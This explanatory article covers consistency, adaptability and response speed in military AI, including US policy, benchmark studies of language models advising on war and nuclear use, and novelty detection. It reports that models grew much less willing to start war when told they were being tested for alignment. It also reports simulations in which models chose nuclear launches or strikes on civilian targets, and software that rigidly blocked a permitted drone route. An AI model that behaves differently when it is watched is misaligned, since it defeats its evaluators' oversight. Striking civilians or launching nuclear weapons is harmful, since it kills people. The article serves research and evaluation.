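# Consistency, Adaptability and Response Speed in Autonomous Military AI

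## What do consistency, adaptability and speed mean, and why are they asked of military AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in software that sorts surveillance footage and proposes targets, and in drones, missiles and vehicles that carry out part of a mission without a person steering them. The people who buy, command and test these systems commonly want them to be consistent, adaptable and fast. A consistent system makes similar decisions in similar cases. An adaptable system continues to behave acceptably in situations its designers did not foresee. A fast system responds in time to be useful. Civilian uses of AI can require the same qualities, but war makes them harder to achieve because opponents deliberately change their methods, radio links fail, and a wrong decision may kill someone.

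### A patrol drone loses its link

Suppose an unarmed drone flies ahead of a supply convoy while an operator watches its video and approves each change of plan. Jamming cuts the operator's link. Moments later, the drone's camera picks up a farm truck on a side track, heading for the road. The truck has metal plates welded to its sides and looks unlike anything in the recognition software's training images. It will reach the road in about twenty seconds. The drone can warn the convoy over a short-range radio, follow the truck, or continue on its route.

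Consistency means making the same decision in cases that do not differ in any relevant respect. Two drones of the same model that see the same truck from the same angle should make the same decision, and each should make it again the next day. It can be hard to define which differences are relevant. A change in the truck's paint should not affect the decision unless the new paint is a red cross. A drone can also be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it ignores every plated truck.

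The truck is a novel (or out-of-distribution) input, one unlike those the system was trained and tested on. Adaptability is the ability to keep acting acceptably on such inputs. The software may generalise and treat the object as a truck despite the plates, it may defer to a person, or engineers may update it afterwards. With the link down, the software cannot defer to anyone, and an update would help only later patrols, so the drone must generalise or fall back on a cautious default. A simple response can be enough, such as detecting that the truck is unfamiliar and warning the convoy.

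Response time runs from the first usable signal to the completed action, including any human approval. If the software needs a tenth of a second and the approval takes forty seconds, the response time is about forty seconds. "Speed of the warfighter" means fast enough to serve the decisions of the people in the fight, which is often slower than a machine's top speed. A convoy driver, for example, gains nothing from a warning that arrives in two milliseconds instead of half a second. A fast system can still be late if it starts only after the attack has begun, a period known in military slang as "right of bang."

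The requirements conflict within those twenty seconds. A second look from another angle would make a misreading less likely but use up the time. One fixed rule for everything unfamiliar is easy to apply consistently, but it treats a nervous farmer and an armoured car the same way.

Military writers often describe such episodes with the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The system observes by taking in data, here the camera frame, and orients by using what it already knows to judge whether the object is a truck and whether it is a threat. It then decides and acts, and the act changes the situation, which gives it something new to observe. Boyd was interested in contests, where the side that completes its loop sooner leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already passed. Speed concerns the whole loop. A novel input causes problems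 mostly at the orienting step, and if the system orients badly, a faster loop only makes it take the wrong action sooner.

### Trust, advice and supervision

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves reliance for a stated task under stated conditions. The same drone may be trustworthy for spotting ordinary cars in daylight but untrustworthy for spotting plated trucks at dusk. Trust, by contrast, is the user's attitude toward the system, and a confident-looking display can raise it without any change to the software. Trust is calibrated when the user's reliance matches what the system can and cannot do.

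A decision aid presents its output to a person, as a mark on a map or a ranked list of targets, while a system that acts turns its output into movement or force without a person in between. Inconsistency in an aid does less direct harm because the user, given enough time, may notice that it rated the same truck hostile on Monday and harmless on Tuesday. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that policy should depend on a system's function, not its hardware. They say software that commands drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon system once it can select and engage targets without a human operator.

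*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, gives the official US definitions. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is operator-supervised if operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them, time the shot and home in on them. The distinction therefore depends on who selects the target. An operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks has selected a target group, but if the operator names only a model of tank and the weapon searches for tanks of that model, the weapon is autonomous.

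People also use looser terms, in which a person is "in the loop" if the system waits for their approval and "on the loop" if they watch and can intervene. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants the official definitions updated rather than replaced, and says no one in the field can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Part of the reason may be that people apply the word "autonomous" to whole machines. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, point out that autonomy belongs to particular functions, and that having an autonomous function doesn't make a whole machine autonomous. The patrol drone steers itself all day, but an operator approves every change of plan until the jamming starts. When the drone loses its link, it becomes unsupervised in about a second, with no change to its software.

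### Where the requirements come from

Consistency matters largely for practical reasons. Commanders need to know what a system will do to include it in a plan, and testers can try only a sample of situations, so their results apply to untested situations only if the system treats similar cases alike. Adaptability matters because enemies adapt. Speed has the most explicit official backing. The US military revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new doctrine states that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" because of its speed and adversaries' progress in AI.

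The three requirements come from several documents, and none of the four compared below sets out all three in the senses given above. The oldest is the Department of Defense's list of AI ethical principles, adopted in February 2020, which requires the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Directive 3000.09 reprints that list and adds rules for weapons. Annett and Giordano, of the US National Defense University but writing in their own names, propose performance standards for a scheme in which the machine performs and a human evaluates. The newest is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. The table gives the wording in each document that is closest to the three requirements.

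| Text | Nearest to consistency | Nearest to adaptability | Nearest to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 principles | "Reliable": safe and effective within "explicit, well-defined uses" | "Governable": able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" | Nothing |
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Weapons "function as anticipated" | Algorithms that engineers can rapidly reprogram on "new input data" | Engagements end "within a timeframe" that commanders intend |
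| Annett and Giordano | Outputs "remain consistent with" legal and ethical limits | "Adaptability to situational flux" | "Temporal responsiveness" |
| White House, NSPM-11 | "Reliability": performing as required under given conditions | "Robustness": holding performance even outside intended conditions | Nothing among its definitions |

The consistency column is the weakest. All its entries are about whether the system meets an outside standard (a specification, an expectation or the law), and a system can meet such a standard on average while treating two nearly identical cases differently. For example, a classifier that has to be right 95 times in 100 passes whether its five errors fall on five difficult images or are scattered at random over repeated views of an easy one. The classifier is inconsistent only in the second case, but its score is the same in both. The principle "equitable",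 which commits the department to minimising unintended bias, is arguably closer to the idea of treating like cases alike than "reliable" is.

The official texts differ on adaptability. The 2020 principles call for testing and assurance within a system's defined uses, while the White House memorandum's concept of robustness also covers conditions outside those its designers intended. A developer can meet both standards, but testing a system within its defined uses provides little evidence of how it will perform outside them.

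Only Annett and Giordano treat speed as a measure of merit. The directive's timeframe is an outer limit, and a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within it must break off or get further input from an operator. Annett and Giordano accept that keeping a human evaluator in their scheme may slow it down, but argue that the delay allows better judgement about proportionality and harm to bystanders, which they believe no current algorithm can assess.

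Outside the United States, the agreed wording is mostly about human control and much less about performance. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through context-appropriate involvement, NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement of September 2025. At the United Nations, the American and Russian delegations got two performance requirements removed from a draft, that autonomous weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably", according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of Washington Post reporting. This account is second-hand and does not give the delegations' reasons.

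### Directive 3000.09 and the order to revise it

The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and released the first major update in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the original, analysed the update. The directive's central standard is that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each strike, so the standard is weaker than many readers assume.

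The Department of Defense requires testers to establish sufficient confidence that an autonomous weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against enemies who take countermeasures. The weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design limits engagements in time and area, that it accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Substantial changes to an approved weapon require a new review.

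Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms by hitting materiel targets (objects, as opposed to people) in "time-critical or saturation attacks";
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also against materiel targets;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

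The exemption for bases and crewed platforms allows a fast response, since a crew under missile attack may have no time to choose each target. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Two definitions in the directive's glossary matter for adaptability. Failure covers "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as well as broken parts and degraded communications (the directive has no separate rule for a lost link). Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A weapon that held its fire whenever it met something unfamiliar would be very safe in terms of unintended engagements but would not satisfy this definition.

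The directive covers weapons only. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms, so the patrol drone above falls outside it altogether.

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum dated 5 June 2026, gave the department 90 days to issue an updated directive and ordered a review every year after that. Annett and Giordano had asked for a review every two to three years. The memorandum pushes for both faster adoption of AI and more assurance, calling for the most advanced commercial models "without delay" and for standard methods of test, evaluation, verification and validation within 120 days. It sets no required response time or maximum error rate for systems.

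The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether a new directive followed. No replacement text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that anyone can cite with confidence. The department could have issued a new directive without publishing it, since it had changed its targeting doctrine that spring without telling the public. Congress may settle part of the matter. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

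### What militaries field in 2026

Drones now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, by CSIS's estimate, but most have little autonomy. They depend on a continuous link to an operator, and a single strike by a small first-person-view drone takes three to six people. The AI in routine use there mainly recognises targets and helps with navigation. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that runs a whole mission by itself, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first claim is safer, since they give no performance data for the V2U. Ships and bases have used a form of autonomy for decades, in defences that can fire on incoming missiles while an operator supervises.

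Decision aids have spread further. Ukraine's Delta software combines feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors into one picture of the battlefield. The Pentagon made its targeting software, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme in March 2026. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, but the revised doctrine describes future AI that initiates actions while humans monitor.

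The US military plans to use more autonomous systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for autonomous and robotic forces is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The US Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, other fires and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

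It is unclear how far the written requirements reach the engineers. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, which surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, which were issued in 2021 and grew out of earlier ethical principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody would find out whether a fielded system still makes decisions as it did in testing. Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

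## When are a machine's decisions consistent, and how is that measured?

To check whether a fielded system still decides as it did in testing, a tester has to define "the same decision in the same case" in a way that can be counted. The phrase covers at least four properties, and a system can have one while lacking the others. The table uses the patrol drone as the test subject.

| Property | Test | Measure |
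|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | Give the software the same frame of the plated truck many times | Agreement rate: the share of cases in which all runs (or of pairs in which both runs) give the same decision |
| Consistency under irrelevant change | Repaint the truck, or reword an order without changing its meaning | Flip rate: the share of cases in which the change alters the decision |
| Like-case consistency | Show it two different trucks that match in every respect that should count | The share of matched pairs that get the same decision |
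| Agreement across copies | Give the same frame to every drone in the fleet | The share of pairs of drones that make the same decision |

A flip rate means little without the rate at which identical runs agree. Suppose a model chooses between two options and picks one of them 90 percent of the time. Two identical runs will then disagree 18 percent of the time, so an 18 percent flip rate after a rewording does not show that the rewording had any effect.

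None of these measures concerns correctness. A drone that ignores every plated truck gets a perfect score on all four.

### Ninety-eight percent, fifty times

When one lapse in a series is enough to do serious harm, the useful measure is the chance of success on all k attempts. Suppose a system chooses the approved option 98 percent of the time, and each decision is independent of the others. Its chance of doing so in all k decisions is 0.98 to the power k, which is 90 percent for five decisions but only about 36 percent for 50. To have a 95 percent chance of making 50 decisions without a lapse, it would need to choose the approved option about 99.9 percent of the time.

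The independence assumption matters a great deal. A fixed system could also average 98 percent by getting 98 kinds of case in 100 right every time and the other two wrong every time. If testers pick one case at random and give it to each system 50 times, that random system has a 36 percent chance of getting all 50 attempts right. The fixed system has a 98 percent chance, but when it fails, it fails on all 50. Testers may be able to find the two kinds of case the fixed system gets wrong and forbid its use there, but the random system's errors aren't confined to particular kinds of case, and a rare failure may take thousands of trials to appear.

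### Why the same case gets different answers

An image classifier gives each frame a score and compares it with a threshold. The same file nearly always gets the same score, but a moving camera never captures the same frame twice, because the light changes and the drone sways. These variations don't change the label of an ordinary car that scores far above the threshold. However, a plated truck might score 0.51 in one frame and 0.49 in the next, and with a threshold of 0.5 its label will flicker. Engineers can steady the label by averaging over several frames, but this takes time.

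Language models vary for other reasons. To write each word or word fragment, a model computes a probability for every candidate and draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidates, and at a temperature of zero the model always takes the most likely one. At higher temperatures, one different word early in an answer can change the final recommendation.

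*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) reports the first careful measurement of this in a military setting, though the models it tested are now old. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, advised the US president in a fictional Taiwan Strait crisis. Each model wrote 20 free-text answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared all 190 pairs of its answers using a score that is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the score, they altered ordinary texts in known ways. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They took 0.25 as the point at which two answers differ in substance, and all five models showed such differences.

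One pair of GPT-4 answers had an inconsistency score of 0.73. Both plans called for going to the United Nations, but one also called for withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel, while the other called for spending $200 million on automated defence systems and letting crews use non-lethal force. The score is calculated by comparing texts, so it can overstate the disagreement between two plans that share a central element.

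Lowering the temperature made the answers more consistent, but even at 0.2 they differed in substance. At a temperature of zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning caused about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2. According to the paper's abstract, rewording can cause more inconsistency than sampling. The results support this only for heavier changes to the prompt, which replaced the crisis, the countries or the adviser's role. For most of the models tested this way, those changes caused about as much variation as a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo they caused more than a temperature of 1 did.

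Newer models are still inconsistent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. They ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of these prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. If all the prompts were equally hard, a model that picked its most frequent option about 84 percent of the time would score 43 percent. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

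Agreement was higher on other questions, at 65 percent on arms control, 63 percent on stopping another state's nuclear programme, and 99 percent on whether to acquire nuclear weapons. This may be partly because those questions had only two or three options, which left less room to disagree.

The order of the options is another source of variation. Jensen and colleagues shuffled it on every run, so their agreement rates reflect both order and sampling. Order mattered little in the escalation scenarios, where each position on the list received between 16.5 and 22.7 percent of choices and 20 would be neutral. But on the two-option arms control questions, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second option 65 percent of the time, which may explain part of its poor agreement there. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, so it's unknown whether a panel of officers would do better than 43 percent.

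### Changes that should not matter

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested how adding one sentence to a prompt affected the answers of 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described the war's chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either high or low, which makes 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times with the original prompt and ten times with this sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

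The sentence has no bearing on the merits of the war, yet average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The models also weighed the facts differently. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12. This shift occurred mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. Once Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower spread of scores, the average weight on civilian victims had barely changed. A tester who announces the purpose of a test may therefore be measuring a decision rule that the model doesn't use elsewhere.

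Language can matter just as much. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones.

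Touchent then kept the winning position and told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. When it was told to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. A poor translation of the scenario can't explain that difference, because the scenario was in English both times.

Five of the nine models showed no effect of language, because they launched in nearly every condition. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every language and scenario, including scenarios in which its side would have won anyway. Launching was always the winning move under the game's rules, so it was a mistake only by a moral standard that the prompt left out. By that standard, the model was consistent but nearly always wrong. Jensen and colleagues found a milder case in Gemini, which was the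 most consistent of their eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

### Rare choices in long simulations

In these experiments, models mostly answer one question at a time. In a long exchange, the model's input includes everything written so far, so it differs between two conversations that reach the same question by different routes. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, warns that a model that seems restrained in one context may behave very differently in another.

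In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, six fictional nations, all run by the same model, took 14 turns and chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Five of the actions broke the legal rule of distinction between civilian and military objects because they were strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Another five were strikes on dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations.

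| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Civilian strikes were a small share of all actions. If every nation used its three actions, a run contained 252 actions, so even LLaMA's average comes to about 1.4 percent. As in the 98 percent example, the rate per decision was low, but two thirds of LLaMA's runs still included at least one civilian strike.

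The civilian strikes were not independent, however. Gemini's 27 all fell in five runs, or 16.7 percent of its runs. If they had been spread at random, about 59 percent of its runs would have contained at least one. All three models averaged roughly five civilian strikes per affected run. Retaliation could explain this clustering, but so could the fact that all six nations shared one model and read the same summary of events, and the study's design can't separate the two explanations.

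Harm also grew over time. Drinkall gave each strike on a dual-use or civilian target a casualty value based on past attacks, and the average value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A commander who sampled only the opening turns would have underestimated the harm.

In another test, Drinkall changed only the region named in the scenario. This made no detectable difference to civilian strikes, but Gemini hit dual-use targets 1.82 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. These results are better for comparing models than for predicting what any of them would do in a real headquarters. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human baseline.

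### Steering a model to one kind of decision-maker

If models have unstable or unwanted tendencies, a user might try to give them a chosen character and hold them to it. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tried this in medical triage, where experts often disagree about whom to treat first. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios and labelled the answers by whether they showed a high or low level of one of six attributes:

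- protocol focus, or following the rule even when that seems wasteful;
- fairness, or valuing no patient more for their group, identity or past actions;
- risk aversion;
- continuing care, or staying with the current patient;
- moral desert, or favouring patients who have behaved well;
- utilitarianism, or doing the most good for the whole group.

The researchers then told a model which attribute to display and at what level, and counted how often it chose the matching answer. Without any instruction, Llama 2 13B matched the high-level answers 49 percent of the time and the low-level ones 51 percent. With the instruction, it matched them 80 and 76 percent of the time. The researchers also tested voting, in which the model answered five times under the wanted instruction and five times under its opposite, and the second set counted as votes against the options chosen. Voting raised the figures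 to 83 and 86 percent.

Voting removes random variation, but it can't correct a model that misapplies the instruction. Falcon 7B's score on high-level targets fell from 61 percent without steering to 47 percent with steering and voting. The models were small, and the test had only three scenarios for protocol focus and six for fairness.

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrected frequent labelling errors in this dataset and expanded it to 200 scenarios. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it matched 88 percent of high-level targets but only 22 percent of low-level ones. A model that gave the same answers whatever the target would score 88 percent on high-level targets and 12 percent on low-level ones, so GPT-4o's answers changed little with the target.

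The method raised the scores to 90.5 and 68 percent. The model lists each option's features and weights them by the stated priority. The method then drops features whose weight falls below a cutoff, adds up the rest and picks the option with the highest total. If the priority is fairness, the severity of an injury should stay in and the patient's social identity should drop out, so two patients who differ only in rank would get the same total. This design comes close to ensuring like-case consistency. But the model sets the weights, and human reviewers said the scoring and filtering steps most needed improvement.

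### Is uniformity a fault in war?

One objection to requiring consistency at all is that no two engagements are alike and a good commander judges each case individually, so a machine that applies one pattern everywhere lacks a quality needed in war. Philosophers known as moral particularists would go further and say that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another.

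Fixed rules can fail in this way. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022), a report for the Australian defence department, presents invented scenarios for a planned system in which one operator manages many uncrewed vehicles. In one, an operator urgently needs a surveillance drone and sees a short route through civilian airspace. It's late at night, and air traffic control has no objection. The software blocks the route anyway, apparently because a rule forbids civilian airspace, and the drone arrives after the mission has ended.

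Consistency doesn't require that outcome, because clearance from air traffic control is a relevant difference. A commander who judges particulars has to be consistent in the same sense, and should be able to point to a relevant difference between any two cases they decide differently. The objection also doesn't apply to the results on repeated runs. When a model gets the same question five times and recommends a nuclear threat in only some of its answers, nothing about the case has changed except the order of the options.

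A military user could also want variation because enemies exploit predictable opponents. That is a good reason to vary patrol times and routes, where several choices are equally acceptable, but not to vary who counts as a target.

The harder problem is who decides what is relevant. The law settles some of it, as with a red cross on a vehicle. Commanders settle more through rules of engagement, and engineers settle some without telling anyone. In the airspace scenario, the operator can't see which rule caused the refusal. In another of the Australian scenarios, two operators do the same training exercise. The software classifies one of them as overloaded and starts assigning vehicles itself, and more of that operator's missions fail. The designers considered the operator's workload relevant, but the operator might reasonably say the system treated the same exercise differently.

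Testers also make this choice whenever they report a flip rate. Shrivastava and colleagues assumed that advice should stay the same when the country or the adviser's role changes, but they concede that this may not hold. In the nuclear benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some differences in advice may be appropriate.

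The list of relevant differences has to be written before the system makes its decisions. Otherwise anyone can excuse any pair of decisions by finding some difference between them. The natural person to decide what goes on the list is whoever will answer for the system's use, usually a commander with legal advice rather than the engineer or the model.

### Copies share their mistakes

Armed forces buy many copies of a system, and copies that run the same software on the same input normally make the same decisions. This makes a fleet easier to plan with, but also means that the copies make the same mistakes at the same time.

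Two fleets of drones can have the same average accuracy but very different chances of every drone being wrong at once. Suppose each of 50 drones judges a truck correctly 98 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, one drone is wrong on average, the chance that at least one is wrong is 64 percent, and the chance that all 50 are wrong is practically zero. If the drones are identical copies looking at the same image, they are all right 98 percent of the time and all wrong 2 percent of the time.

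Using one copy to check another has the same weakness. A majority vote among three systems with independent errors cuts a 2 percent error rate to about 0.12 percent, but a vote among three identical copies leaves it at 2 percent. The rate for a real fleet falls between these two, because each drone views the truck from a different angle and some may be running an older version of the software.

Buying models from several developers may help, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Jensen and colleagues could statistically distinguish 27 of the 28 pairs among their eight models on escalation, but none on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons. In Chupilkin's study, the same irrelevant sentence moved all 20 models, which came from 13 families of developers, in the same direction.

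## What should a system do with a situation it has never seen?

Copies of a model make the same mistakes, so an input that fools one drone may fool the whole fleet. Novel inputs are a likely source of these mistakes. Designers can't list them all in advance, but they can decide how the system should behave when it encounters one.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a research programme on this problem from 2019 to 2023. The call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novel situations as those that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions. By this definition, whether a situation is novel depends on the system. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that assumes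 missiles fly at most 50 km. A missile that flies 51 km is novel to that software, but the extra kilometre will rarely affect a decision.

### Five kinds of novelty

The table uses the patrol drone and similar systems as examples.

| Kind of novelty | Example | Why a trained model can be confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar object, new conditions | An ordinary truck in snow | In training, trucks went with certain colours and shadows, and these are now missing or misleading |
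| New object | The truck with welded plates | The model has to choose among the labels it knows |
| New enemy behaviour | Missile launchers that always stayed put begin to move | All past data supports the old pattern |
| Deliberate deception | A decoy that looks like a launcher | The enemy picked the decoy because it has the features the model relies on |
| Changed rules or aims | A new no-fire zone covers the track | The model identifies everything correctly but applies a rule that no longer holds |

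An image classifier can give a high percentage to a label that fits a new object badly, because the percentage only measures how well that label fits compared with the others. The classifier typically computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100 by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the labels are tank, truck and car, and the plated truck gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The three results are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so "tank" gets 94 percent. If the scores had been −6, −9 and −10, because the object resembled none of the labels very much, "tank" would still get 94 percent, since only the differences between the scores affect the percentages.

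A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input doesn't, as when a truck appears in snow for the first time. In a concept shift, the right answer changes even though the input may look the same. For example, if the enemy starts moving fighters in ordinary farm trucks, or a commander declares a no-fire zone, the camera image still looks familiar. Software that checks only for unfamiliar images will miss the change, so it needs another source of information, such as new orders.

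Chadwick and colleagues, most of them from US Navy laboratories, describe a simulated mission in which an AI agent sends a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition store defended by surface-to-air missiles. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles have their usual range. When their range increases, they shoot the jet down, and the agent keeps sending more aircraft, which are also shot down, because it hasn't detected the change.

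The best-known story about deception appears in Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which retells a DARPA official's account of a detector that engineers had trained for several days on Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The detector caught none of them. The account is second-hand and includes no test data, so we can't tell from it how often such tricks work. But it is plausible, because a moving box has few of the features of a walking person, and the Marines didn't need to know how the software worked.

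### Three ways to respond

The system can generalise, which means applying what it has learned without treating the case as special. This works when the features that matter stay the same. If the software recognises trucks by their wheels, cab and movement, the metal plates may make no difference. Generalising takes no extra time, but a bad guess looks just like a good one, so there is no warning when it fails.

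Another option is for the software to withhold its normal decision when a situation is too unfamiliar. It computes a novelty score and asks a person what to do if the score is above a threshold that engineers set in advance. If it can't ask anyone, it carries out a default action its designers chose beforehand. The safe default depends on the job. Holding fire is usually safe for a weapon that hunts vehicles, but a ship could be lost if the system holding fire is its last defence against a missile.

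The system can also learn from the novel case. *OpenMIND* (Musliner, Pelican and colleagues) describes an agent that does this. When something unexpected happens, such as a plan failing or an unknown object appearing, the agent generates possible explanations, turns them into ideas it can test, and tries one. If the idea works, the agent changes its later plans. In one trial in a game similar to Minecraft, the novelty was an axe that reduced the effort needed to turn trees into logs. The right response was to use an axe if the agent already had one, but not to make one, because making it took more effort than it could save.

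Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that it gets better at handling adverse events by going through them, as an immune system does. To benefit, the system must survive the first such event and then face another. Changing a fielded model also carries risks.

### What a novelty detector lets through

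Some detectors score an image's novelty by measuring how far the model's internal representation of it lies from those of the training images. Others run several separately trained models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. A model can also have "unknown" as one of its possible outputs, which engineers call abstention.

Every detector of unfamiliar objects misses some of them and wrongly flags some familiar ones. Suppose a surveillance system picks up 1,000 familiar contacts (objects its sensors have found) and 50 unfamiliar ones in a day. Its detector catches 80 percent of the unfamiliar contacts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the familiar ones. The system therefore misses 10 unfamiliar contacts and refers 90 contacts to an operator, of which 40 are unfamiliar and 50, more than half, are false alarms.

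Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row of the table shows the example above, and the other two rows use invented figures for the same detector. The last column assumes the operator needs 40 seconds per contact.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar caught | Familiar flagged | Contacts referred | Unfamiliar missed | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | 35 | 25 | 23 minutes |
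| Middle | 80% | 5% | 90 | 10 | 1 hour |
| Low | 96% | 20% | 248 | 2 | 2 hours 45 minutes |

A novelty detector can't make up for an inaccurate model, because the model can also misidentify familiar contacts. If the model is right about 98 percent of the 950 familiar contacts that the detector doesn't flag, it is wrong about 19 of them. That is more than the 10 unfamiliar contacts that the detector missed, some of which the model may still identify correctly.

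Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, argue that designers should build such checks around the consequences of the decisions that depend on them. For example, if acting on a wrong identification is 50 times as bad as making a referral, the system should refer every contact that it has more than a 2 percent chance of misidentifying. The model's estimate of that chance then needs to be accurate only near the 2 percent threshold, because errors elsewhere wouldn't change the decision.

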